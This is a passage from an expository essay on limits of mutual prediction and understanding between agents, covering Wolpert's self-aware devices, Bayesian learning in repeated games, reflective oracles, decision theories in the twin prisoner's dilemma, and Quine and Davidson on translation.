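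Wolpert thinks observation requires more than this. Suppose a camera records a tree falling in a forest but stores the video in a code that a scientist can't break. The scientist doesn't observe the fall by watching the video, even though the pattern on the screen depends on what happened to the tree. The pattern carries meaning only if someone can use it to answer questions about the tree. Near the end of *Physical limits of inference*, he therefore adds the question to the definition of a device.

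### Adding a question to the device

A self-aware device has three parts: a setup function X, a conclusion function Y and a question function Q. In each possible history of the world, Q gives the question the device is asking. A question must have a true yes-or-no answer in every history, so Wolpert treats the question as a function that gives +1 or −1 for each history. If the actual history is u, the device is asking Q(u), the true answer is [Q(u)](u), and the device is right if Y(u) equals that answer.

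The definition also requires that each question can occur with either answer, so a device that answered yes every time it asked about rain would not qualify.

To count as self-aware under this definition, a device only has to represent which question it is answering, and it may do so with a person's help. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, and the device needn't have a self-model or any questions about itself. For example, a computer that calculates tomorrow's temperature might hold no record of what its output is about, while the scientist using it knows. In that case, the computer and the scientist together are a self-aware device.

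Suppose Ann reads a thermometer outside her window, where the temperature, rounded to a whole degree, is always between −20 and 40. She can ask 61 questions, from "Is it −20?" to "Is it 40?" Q gives the question she has in mind, Y gives her answer, and X gives the state of the thermometer and whatever else prepares her to answer.

### Being able to ask and being right

A quantity is intelligible to a self-aware device if, for each value the quantity can have, one of the device's questions is whether the quantity has that value. Temperature is intelligible to Ann, but air pressure isn't, because none of her 61 questions is about pressure.

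The definition requires a question for each value but doesn't require questions that group values together. Ann has no question that means "Is it above freezing?", so whether it is above freezing is not intelligible to her, even though temperature is. In his later paper, Wolpert gives a similar example about answering, in which a thermometer may always be able to tell whether it is ten degrees without always being able to tell whether it is above freezing. A person can work out that it is above freezing if the thermometer reports ten degrees, but if the thermometer reports that it isn't ten, the temperature could be five or minus five.

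Being able to ask about a quantity is different from being right about it. If Ann's thermometer gets stuck at ten degrees, temperature is still intelligible to her, but she will be wrong on many days. Wolpert calls a device infallible if, in every history, it correctly answers whatever question it is asking. Someone whose only questions are "Is it ten?" and "Is it eleven?" could be infallible, but the temperature would not be intelligible to her.

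A device may also have a question that nobody can reliably get it to ask. For example, Ann might wonder whether it is thirty degrees only when the idea occurs to her. Wolpert proves that an infallible device weakly infers any quantity that is intelligible to it, provided that each of its questions has a setup that guarantees the device asks it. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the box with the lamp also had a switch that made the lamp light at every temperature except ten degrees. The box could then weakly infer whether it is ten degrees, even though it would still have no questions.

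### Counting the questions

One self-aware device is intelligible to another if the second can ask about every combination of question and answer that the first can produce. For Ann to be intelligible to Ben, he must be able to ask, for each of her questions and each of the two answers, whether she is asking that question and giving that answer. Wolpert proves that no two self-aware devices with finitely many questions are intelligible to each other.

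His proof compares the number of questions with the number of combinations of question and answer. Suppose Ann has four questions. Each can be answered yes or no, which makes eight combinations, so Ben needs at least eight questions. But eight questions give Ben sixteen combinations, so Ann would need at least sixteen questions, and she has only four. In general, if Ann has n questions and Ben has m, then m must be at least 2n and n must be at least 2m. So n must be at least 4n, which is impossible for any finite number of questions.

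The theorem applies even when the devices' setups aren't independent, such as when a cable makes Ann and Ben ask their questions in step. It also applies to a device and itself, so Ann is not intelligible to herself. If she added eight questions to cover her eight combinations, she would have twelve questions and twenty-four combinations, with no questions about the sixteen new combinations. Adding a monitor to the systems that Fields and colleagues studied fails in a similar way.

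One of the two devices can be intelligible to the other. With eight questions, Ben can cover everything Ann might ask and answer, but he has none left for other subjects, such as the weather.

Suppose Ann and Ben each need to find out only which question the other is asking, not its answer. The counting argument no longer rules this out, but Wolpert shows that if the devices are finite, they must have the same number of questions, and every question must be about which question the other is asking. Neither can ask about anything else, such as whether it is raining. If they have four questions each, Ann's first is "Is Ben asking his first question?", her second is "Is Ben asking his second question?", and so on, and Ben's four questions are about hers in the same way.

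### How much the limit matters

The shortfall is small when measured in memory. Suppose Ann stores the number of her current question in 20 bits, which allows 2^20 questions. Her answer takes one more bit, so there are 2^21 combinations, and Ben can number his questions about them with 21 bits. He needs only one more bit than Ann, but they can't each have one more bit than the other.

The theorem also depends on the rule that each value needs a separate question. Without this rule, Ben could identify any one of Ann's eight combinations with three questions, by numbering the combinations from 000 to 111 and asking whether each digit in turn is 1. If Ann and Ben both do this, four questions each are enough, three about the other's combination and one about the weather. Wolpert mentions binary digits as an alternative when he discusses how to define weak inference, and notes that they would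 generally allow devices with fewer setups. He keeps one question per value for simplicity, partly because using binary digits would require choosing how to encode the values.

Ben would have to ask his three questions one after another, because a self-aware device asks only one question in each history. Wolpert treats a device at a later time as another device, so this plan uses three devices that share their results. Ann's question and answer would also have to stay the same in the meantime, perhaps because she wrote them down. Under these conditions, the theorem still implies that at least one of the two has no single question that would confirm a particular combination. It doesn't show that either must remain ignorant of what the other is doing.

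### Devices with infinitely many questions

The counting argument fails for infinite sets of questions, because doubling an infinite set does not make it larger. For instance, the even numbers can be paired one-to-one with all the whole numbers. In the infinite case, Wolpert's theorem requires only that the two sets of questions can be paired in this way.

Two devices with infinitely many questions can in fact be intelligible to each other. Suppose Ben numbers his questions as follows:

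1. Is it raining?
2. Is Ann asking her question 1 and answering yes?
3. Is Ann asking her question 1 and answering no?
4. Is Ann asking her question 2 and answering yes?
5. Is Ann asking her question 2 and answering no?

The list continues in the same way, with two questions about each of Ann's questions. Ann has the same list with Ben's name in place of hers. Every combination that either can produce has a place on the other's list. Both can still ask about rain, and even if they put a thousand questions about the weather first, they would have enough numbers for the rest.

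The questions quickly become hard to follow. Ben's question 5 is whether Ann is asking "Is Ben asking whether it is raining, and answering yes?" and is answering no. A device that could ask any question on the list would also need memory without a fixed limit, because the numbers keep getting longer. The list only gives Ann and Ben questions to ask and doesn't help them find the right answers.

### Asking only about the answers

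Ann and Ben could instead ignore each other's questions and try to find out only the answers. Each needs to ask just two questions, "Is the other answering yes?" and "Is the other answering no?", so devices that can ask very few questions can do it.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both infallible, and each has, for each of the two questions, a setup that guarantees they ask it. By Wolpert's theorem about infallible devices, each would weakly infer the other's answer. But two devices with independent setups can't infer each other, so at least one of them must sometimes be wrong or have no setup that guarantees one of the questions. Wolpert's own statement of this result adds the condition that the two devices infer each other, which is unnecessary and can never hold when their setups are independent.

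A device might also try to check another's work. Wolpert says that one device corrects another if it has at least one setup that guarantees it accurately reports whether the other has answered its question correctly. Although this standard is low, he proves that for every device there is a self-aware device that the first can't correct.

Suppose Ben answers questions about tomorrow's weather and is right exactly when Ann's answer is no. If we ask Ann whether Ben is right, her answer must be wrong, because he is wrong if she says yes and right if she says no. The device in Wolpert's proof can give only one answer to each of its questions, which breaks his rule that both answers must be possible. Ben doesn't have this problem as long as tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on what Ann says. Cara could correct him, because her answers don't affect whether he is right.

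It is harder to say what it would mean for Ann to infer that Ben can infer the weather. Weak inference is a guarantee about all possible histories together, so whether Ben can infer the weather is the same in every history. Wolpert's devices can infer only quantities with at least two possible values, so Ann can't infer this one. Wolpert suggests choosing a smaller set of histories in which Ben's answers come with a guarantee, and asking whether Ann can infer that the actual history is in that set. He leaves the details for future work.

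### When a copy has the same questions

Wolpert's definition of copies compares only which answers are possible in which setups, ignoring labels, and he never extends it to questions. Copies can have independent setups, so they may also be what he calls "distinguishable".

This definition can count very different instruments as copies. Suppose a thermometer has a switch with two positions, one for "Is it ten degrees?" and one for "Is it twenty degrees?", and a barometer has a similar switch for two levels of pressure. Each instrument can show yes or no in either position, so all four combinations of position and answer are possible for both, which makes them copies. Wolpert describes two copies used for prediction as doing the same computation for the same input. That is true of a computer whose setup determines its answer, but the answers of the thermometer and barometer depend on the weather.

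The thermometer and the barometer are no longer alike if we include questions, because people read one for temperature and the other for pressure. Exact copies, with the same program and internal state, have questions that correspond one to one, but these may still not be the same questions. If Ann is in Oslo and her exact copy is in Lima, both might ask "Is it ten degrees here?" Wolpert's definition treats these as two different questions because they can have different true answers.

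If Ann has four questions, so does her exact copy. The copy can produce eight combinations of question and answer, and Ann can ask about at most four of them, even if she asks about nothing else. In one respect an exact copy is the easiest device for her to understand, because each of its questions has a counterpart among her own. But Ann can have the question "Is it ten degrees here?" without having a question about whether the copy is asking it. A device of a completely different design could ask about all eight of the copy's combinations if it had eight questions to spare.

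### Whether a copy needs to ask

One objection to applying this result to copies is that Ann may not need to ask any questions about her copy. If the two are in the same state and receive the same inputs, she can predict what the copy does from what she does herself, as the forked processes could.

The objection is correct about prediction. The theorem is about the number of questions a device can ask, and a device may carry information that doesn't answer any of them. If Ann were a program that printed her current question and answer on a screen, the display would also correctly describe her copy, however many questions she could ask.

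Ann's own answer predicts her copy's only if their surroundings match in the ways that affect the answer. Suppose Ann is in Oslo, where it is ten degrees, and her copy is in Lima, where it is twenty-five. If both ask whether it is ten degrees here, Ann's yes wrongly predicts her copy's answer. Wolpert makes the same point about his own definition. A device may relate setups to answers just as another does and still be unable to reproduce what the other observes in the outside world.

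Even when their surroundings match, Ann can't ask about her copy while using herself as a model of it. Suppose she asks, "Is my copy asking whether it is raining, and answering yes?" The copy is then asking the corresponding question about her, not about rain, so the true answer is always no. To find out what the copy says about rain, she has to ask about rain herself, and then she isn't asking about the copy. She can solve this by keeping a record of her earlier questions and answers. If her notes show that she asked about rain a minute ago and answered yes, then the copy did too.

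Ann could try to replace all the missing questions with a single one, "Is my copy asking what I'm asking and giving the same answer?" If the two are still synchronized, the copy asks this at the same moment, and both are right if they say yes. But if a fault has left the copy asking about rain, the true answer is no. Ann may be in the same state in both cases and so be unable to tell them apart, like the robots that tried to confirm they matched.

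An engineer with both machines in view can do better than either machine alone. Suppose Ann and her copy are identical computers in matching rooms, each with four questions, and the engineer wants to know whether the copy is asking its third question and answering no. Perhaps neither computer can ask this, but the engineer can, and can answer it by looking at Ann's screen because the two computers are alike. Together, the engineer and Ann form a larger self-aware device with at least eight questions about the copy.

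## Two learners that predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same time. The predictor wins if both coins show the same side, and the avoider wins if they don't. In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar contest to argue that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if everything people do has a cause. Suppose the predictor knows the laws of nature and every relevant fact about the avoider, and can calculate what follows from them. An avoider with the same knowledge can calculate the prediction and do the opposite. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the avoider can work it out without being told.

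David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the avoider can't both have time to finish. Suppose the avoider calculates for one hour. A predictor with two hours could follow that calculation to its end and be right. To outwit this predictor, the avoider would need more than two hours, and then the predictor would need longer still. Either can finish if given enough time, but Scriven's argument requires both to have enough time at once, and no pair of times allows that.

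Whoever has more time wins, which isn't evidence of anything special about human beings. Shortcuts wouldn't let both players succeed, because one can't predict correctly in the same round that the other avoids being predicted. This conflict is also behind Wolpert's theorem on mutual inference. If neither player can finish, each has to choose in some other way, such as by tossing the coin. Then neither can expect to win more than half the time, but each can predict the other in a weaker sense, by correctly giving heads a probability of 50%. Over many rounds, players might learn such probabilities from each other's moves.

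### A grain of truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose the predictor gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the avoider alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, and 99% to the hypothesis that it tosses a fair coin. If the avoider is alternating, each round doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis. Its probability reaches 91% after ten rounds and 99.99% after twenty. If its probability had started at 0%, it would have stayed at 0% no matter how many rounds they played.

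Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the idea in 1993 that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give a probability above zero to the other player's actual strategy. Their theorem applies to an endlessly repeated game in which the players see all earlier moves, know their own payoffs, and always choose what is best given their beliefs. If both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their predictions of the rest of the game eventually become as accurate as we like, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

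The theorem holds even when both players keep changing their behaviour, because each hypothesis describes a whole strategy, including how the other player will react to what it learns. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also restate a limit on how much worse a learner predicts than someone who knows the true strategy. Each time something happens to which a predictor gave probability p, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. The learner's expected total loss, minus that of someone who knew the true strategy, never exceeds log₂(1/w), where w is the probability the learner gave to the truth at the start. If w is 1%, the limit is 6.6 bits over the entire game.

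The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about situations that never come up. A player who always cooperates may wrongly believe that a single defection would set off endless retaliation, and will never discover the mistake.

### Why longer lists don't help

It is hard to guarantee a grain of truth, because each player's strategy depends on its hypotheses about the other. Suppose the predictor expects the avoider to repeat its last move most of the time. The predictor's best strategy is then to play the avoider's last move. An avoider that includes this strategy among its hypotheses will learn to expect it and will switch sides every round, but the predictor has no hypothesis in which the avoider always switches.

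If we added that hypothesis to the predictor's list, the predictor would notice the switching and begin to play the opposite of the avoider's last move. That strategy isn't on the avoider's list. If we added it, the avoider's best strategy would change again, and the predictor's list would be out of date. Meulemans and colleagues call this circular dependency the core of the problem. To escape it, we need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies of players who use that set.

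Making the set very large isn't enough. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many repeated games, if players can learn to predict every strategy in a sufficiently varied set, their best strategies lie outside it. Matching pennies shows the reason, at least for players who follow fixed rules without any element of chance:

1. Suppose the predictor can learn to predict every avoider whose strategy is in some set, and the predictor's own strategy is in the set too.
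2. Suppose the set also contains simple variations on its members. One of these makes the opposite move from the predictor's in every round.
3. An avoider with that strategy always wins.
4. But the strategy is in the set, so the predictor should learn to predict it and start winning. This is a contradiction.

The strategy in the second step is that of Scriven's avoider, but here an opponent might follow it as a rule, without calculating anything about the predictor's mind.

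Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young published another negative result in 2001, for players who don't know each other's exact payoffs. Suppose the predictor gets 1.01 points for matching on heads and 1 point for matching on tails. It has no preference only if the avoider's chance of heads is exactly 100/201, or about 49.75%. At any other value one side is better, and a perfectly rational predictor will play that side every time. An avoider that learned to expect this would exploit it. The predictor would then adjust to the avoider's new behaviour, and the avoider's predictions would be wrong again. Foster and Young proved that when these small differences in payoffs are random, perfectly rational players can't both learn to predict each other, whatever learning rules they use. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but such players don't meet its condition.

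### An oracle that can toss a coin

Nachbar's argument, in the simple form above, fails if the predictor tosses a fair coin, because the opposite of a fair coin toss is another fair coin toss. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used this in 2015 to define a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, including ones no program could answer. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", and the program being asked about may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

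Such an oracle could not exist without random answers. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

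The same thing happens in matching pennies. The predictor asks the oracle whether the avoider's chance of playing heads is greater than one half, and plays heads if yes and tails if no. The avoider asks the same question about the predictor and does the reverse. If the avoider's chance of heads were above one half, the predictor would be certain to play heads, so the avoider would be certain to play tails, which is a contradiction. A chance below one half leads to a similar contradiction. The avoider's chance must therefore be exactly one half, and so must the predictor's. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers rather than from either program, and each program can have the correct probabilities for the other's play.

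Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a very broad class of agents. They started from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, favours the simpler ones, and plans perfectly. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses. Leike and colleagues instead used the set of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle could generate, which includes environments containing other agents of the same kind, planning over the same set. They also proved that players come close to a Nash equilibrium if they explore by sometimes picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acting on it for a while.

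### Hypotheses that include the agent

AIXI treats itself as outside the world it is learning about. Meulemans and colleagues replace its hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about universes. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent therefore predicts its own actions, and after each one it updates its beliefs based on what it did as well as what it observed.

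Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, it and another player always cooperate, and in the other, they always defect. Before the agent acts, it gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating. If it supposes that it will cooperate itself, it rules out the universe where they defect, and the chance rises to 100%. Neither player's move causes the other's in either universe. The agent's move is only evidence about which universe it is in. A learner that had hypotheses only about the other player would stay at 50%, whichever move it considered.

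The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given that it takes that action. Every action must therefore have a nonzero probability, since we can't condition on an event with probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a grain of uncertainty. They describe each agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

An agent can also use its self-model to plan. It considers only its next action and uses the self-model to predict its later ones, so it doesn't have to work out the best action for every future round. The self-model may be poor at first. Once it has learned to predict an agent that looks one step ahead, looking one step ahead again amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead can still fail to reach perfect planning, even when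 its beliefs contain a grain of truth. If it looks further ahead and calculates more accurately as time passes, it gets as close to perfect planning as we like.

### An inductor that predicts its own users

These agents also need a set of hypotheses that contains universes with agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide one, and they propose an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor. It is a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that can query a certain oracle, with more weight on programs with shorter descriptions. The programs can query the oracle about this average, for instance whether it assigns a probability above 0.7 to the next bit being 1. The average and the oracle's correct answers therefore depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one oracle is consistent with its own average, but it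 isn't clear whether there is only one.

The two kinds of oracle have different drawbacks. A reflective oracle can treat a program that runs forever without output as though it predicted heads with an arbitrary probability, such as 70%, whereas the inductor leaves such programs out of its average. But agents that use the inductor must all start with the same prior beliefs. They must also limit how many questions they ask before each action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. Agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors and don't face this limit.

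No ordinary program could do the inductor's job. If one could, an avoider could run it and always choose the move with the lower predicted probability, using a fixed rule for ties. That avoider would be one of the programs in the average, so the inductor would have to learn to predict it, which it could never do. With the oracle in place of an ordinary program, the avoider gets random answers to close questions, so it can't reliably do the opposite of what is predicted. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles can be approximated by a program that repeatedly revises its answers, but nobody can tell how close any particular answer is. These results show that perfect mutual prediction is consistent, but they don't give us two machines that can do it.

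### What a copy costs to describe

Suppose the shortest description of an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A universe that contains this program and an unrelated one of the same length takes about 2,000 bits to describe. If the second program is identical to the first, we only need to add an instruction to repeat it, which might take 20 bits, for a total of 1,020. The 980 bits we save are the information the two programs share.

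Meulemans and colleagues define functional similarity as this kind of shared information. To calculate it, they divide the probability that the agent's beliefs give to a policy and an environment together by the product of their separate probabilities, then take the logarithm. If each extra bit of description halves the probability, the ratio in this example is 2^980, so the functional similarity is 980 bits. They prove that a prior based on description length always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, whichever programming language the descriptions use.

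The link affects how fast the agent can learn. The upper limit on its total loss is 1,020 bits if it allows for copies, but 2,000 bits if it treats its own program and the other as independent. The actual losses may be closer together. Allowing for the link never makes the agent's predictions worse on average over the universes it considers, weighted by their probabilities, but it can make them worse in a universe where the programs are less alike than expected.

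Meulemans and colleagues also suggest that the shorter description gives an agent reason to think the other player is quite likely its copy. This doesn't follow from the halved length alone. The copy is 2^980 times as likely as any particular unrelated program of the same length, but there are about 2^1000 such programs, so together they are 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as the copy. If the instruction to repeat a program took 3 bits, they would be only eight times as likely. The initial probability of a copy therefore depends on the length of that instruction, which varies between programming languages. Evidence can make up for a low initial probability. If unrelated programs match the agent's moves half the time, 30 matches in a row change the odds from a million to one against a copy to about a thousand to one in favour.

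### Using oneself as a model of another mind

Meulemans and colleagues give the example of two copies that don't know they are copies. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player is a copy, cooperating gains a point, because both get 2 instead of 1. If the other player is an independent program, cooperating loses a point whatever that program does. Each agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

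Suppose each player starts with a probability of 10% that the other is a copy, so both defect. Seeing the other make the same move is evidence that it is a copy, because an independent program might have cooperated. This evidence is weaker when persistent defectors are more common. Suppose 2% of independent programs defect forever against a defector, and half of the other programs that are still defecting switch to cooperation each round. The probability of a copy then rises to 44% after three rounds and 58% after four. Both players start to cooperate in the fifth round and never stop. If they had started at 1%, the probability would never have risen above 34%, and they would have defected forever.

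A self-model can also help predict another player in situations that have never come up. If two players have behaved alike for a long time, and one knows how it would respond to a new kind of offer, it can expect the same response from the other. A player with only a record of the other's moves might have no basis for a prediction.

But players whose moves have always matched may not go on matching. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger behave identically until someone defects and then cooperates. Players with the same program can also have different goals. Suppose the predictor and the avoider in matching pennies run the same planning program, and the predictor assumes that the avoider will make the same move it does. Heads and tails then both look like certain wins to the predictor, because it has ignored the one setting that differs between the two players, which is whether to try to match.

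Such a mistake may do little harm in a repeated game. An agent that is 90% sure it faces an exact copy will cooperate with a program that always defects. If the agent uses no random numbers, it can tell from one mismatch that the other isn't an exact copy in matching surroundings, so it loses only one round. In a single-round game, the agent has no chance to correct the mistake.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

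Kalai and Lehrer's players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player considers changing its own strategy on the assumption that the other's stays fixed. Agents that treat their actions as evidence don't reason this way, so Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for them. In one of these, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its beliefs, and these beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens. Agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty come close to such an equilibrium in repeated games.

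Mutual cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose each believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε. However small ε is, each believes that if it defects, the other will too, so neither has a reason to defect. As ε shrinks to zero, the prediction that both cooperate becomes exactly right. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share a publicly known rule for what a deviation would imply about the others. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium under some such rule, so mutual defection remains possible.

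The weak point is the belief about what would happen after a defection, because nothing tests it as long as both agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that when agents also have to learn the payoffs, any fixed behaviour is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous.

An agent can also predict accurately while holding a false idea of how the world works. In another of their examples, the agent has no hypotheses about itself, but one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its moves. Two such agents can settle into mutual cooperation, where each predicts the other perfectly but wrongly believes that its own cooperation causes the other's.

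### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two similar agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each is selfish, and each thinks that the other will match its choice with probability q, whichever choice it makes. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent takes it. Cooperating is worth 3q points, because a cooperator gets 3 if the other agent matches and 0 if it doesn't. Defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better if 3q > 5 − 4q, so q must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 points and defecting 1.4.

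The evidential recommendation depends on how much the agent's choice changes its estimate of the other player's choice, not just on how often the two choices match. Suppose the other player has a 95% chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates, and a 60% chance if it defects. Then cooperating is worth 2.85 points on average and defecting 3.4, so the evidential recommendation is to defect, even though the choices would nearly always match if the agent cooperated.

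Causal decision theory rules out this use of evidence. The agent can't affect the other player's choice, so defecting is still better, whatever q is. David Lewis defended this reasoning for twins in 1979. Defenders of causal decision theory accept that two causal agents get 1 point each where two evidential agents get 3, but they think this is because the twin prisoner's dilemma rewards irrational players.

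Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach because it opens up new ways to cooperate and because it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason is about convenience, and a causal theorist can accept both reasons without agreeing that cooperation is rational.

### Choosing for everyone with the same algorithm

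Under functional decision theory, a third approach, an agent should ask what would happen if its decision algorithm gave one output or another. Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares defend this theory in "Cheating Death in Damascus" (2020). If exact copies run the same algorithm on the same input, its output settles both choices, so the agent compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. The agent ignores correlations that don't depend on its algorithm's output. If cooperative people happened to live in sunnier places, it wouldn't cooperate to get better weather.

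The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticises an earlier account by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His most technical objection is that an agent has to suppose mathematical falsehoods to compare its options. If its algorithm in fact outputs "cooperate" for a certain input, it is mathematically false that the algorithm outputs "defect". In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, including that the agent would get a million points. The agent therefore needs a way to suppose a mathematical falsehood without accepting everything that follows from it. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply one, and that they acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory.

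Schwarz also doubts that functional agents do better overall. An agent whose opponent's move is already fixed gets more by defecting, and someone might punish agents for following the functional theory. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the functional theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. So under the theory he should have children, even though he will be miserable. This argument has the same form as the one in the twin prisoner's dilemma, with the father in place of the twin, but its conclusion is much less attractive.

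As an alternative, Schwarz suggests building causal agents that care about others. If each twin values the other's points as much as its own, cooperating beats defecting by 6 to 5 against a cooperator and by 5 to 2 against a defector. With these payoffs, cooperating is still better in both cases if each twin values the other's points at more than two thirds of its own. This produces cooperation without any claims about algorithms, but it changes what the agents want. It leaves open what a selfish agent should do, and a caring agent will also cooperate with a selfish stranger who takes advantage of it.

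### Copies that are only nearly exact

Levinstein and Soares apply their reasoning to a twin who runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. The forum post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that a close approximation isn't enough. Real agents can't carry out an ideal decision theory exactly, so each approximates it, probably in its own way. One might estimate its expected points from 1,000 random samples and the other from 1,200. These are different algorithms, so supposing a different output for one doesn't change the output of the other. A functional agent should therefore defect, as a causal agent would.

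An evidential agent may still cooperate. Suppose each player independently follows the ideal theory's recommendation 95% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either action. The players match if both follow the recommendation or both depart from it, so q = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, well above 5/7. They would still have reason to cooperate if each followed the recommendation only 83% of the time.

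A defender of the functional theory could say that the agents need only share the part of the algorithm that handles this game. Two programs might plan a journey differently but contain the same few lines for the prisoner's dilemma. The post replies that both agents would have to divide up their decisions in exactly the same way, which is unlikely. A commenter objects that this takes the rules too seriously, because we choose what counts as one algorithm to make a model useful. That would allow cooperation between near-copies, but the theory would then need a rule for how much difference to ignore. Without one, it has the same problem as CliqueBot, which defects against a program that differs from it only by an extra comment.

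The evidential argument also has a gap, because it depends on the agent being uncertain about what the ideal theory recommends. Suppose the agent becomes certain that the theory recommends cooperating. The other player then has a 95% chance of cooperating whatever the agent does, and the agent's own choice gives it no further evidence about the other player's. Cooperating is now worth 2.85 points and defecting 4.8. The post's argument explicitly assumes that nothing breaks the link between the two choices in this way, so it works best for agents that don't yet know what they ought to do.

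## Two agents with different concepts

Two planners run different programs if one draws 1,000 random samples and the other draws 1,200, but they can still have the same concept of cooperation. Agents that learned about the world separately may not share even that. They could make identical predictions from models whose internal variables look nothing alike, and then neither can assume that it has a concept for what the other is tracking.

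Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, argued that translation is subject to a "systematic indeterminacy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example. A rabbit runs past a linguist, and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". She then points to other rabbits, and to an owl, asks "Gavagai?" each time, and notes whether the speaker agrees. Every answer fits her guess, but it also fits "undetached rabbit part", because whenever a rabbit is in view, so is a part of one.

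She could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts, so a yes seems to show that the word means the whole rabbit. But she first has to translate the speaker's phrase for "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits the rival translation too. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test. Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway think it will always fail, because a strange enough translation can fit any new answer.

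Quine concluded that the linguist can't find out what "gavagai" refers to because there is no fact to find out. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory about anything, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once we choose a complete physical theory of the world, we have settled all the facts about trees, but both translations are still open. This reply depends on his view that there is nothing more to meaning than what people's behaviour could reveal.

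That view is harder to hold about an agent we can take apart. Suppose the speaker is a robot, and an engineer finds a counter in its memory that goes up by one for each rabbit, however many ears and feet are showing. This seems to favour "rabbit". A follower of Quine can reply that the engineer now has to translate the counter, which might be counting complete sets of connected rabbit parts. The reply is consistent, but it makes the rival translation longer without changing what anyone should expect the robot to do. Quine himself accepted that translation works in practice. The linguist will choose "rabbit" because she assumes the speaker thinks much as she does.

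### Concepts that nobody could translate

Quine's linguist has too many translations, but an agent might also have concepts that we can't translate at all. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of the idea that all of an agent's concepts are untranslatable.

Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that can be translated into one another. A completely alien scheme would be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we can't translate. We understand what it is for the German sentence "Der Schnee ist weiss" to be true by translating it, since it is true if and only if snow is white. He thinks we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation, so we can't use truth to make sense of a language that nobody could translate.

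Someone might argue in stages that a language could be untranslatable for us. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson replies that we would need some reason to think the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If a Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

Davidson allows that translation can fail locally. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, a different use of the word is more likely. You can conclude this only because you and your friend agree about nearly everything else, such as that there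 is a boat with masts. Davidson concludes that an interpreter must assume that a speaker is right about most things, and that no evidence can force us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

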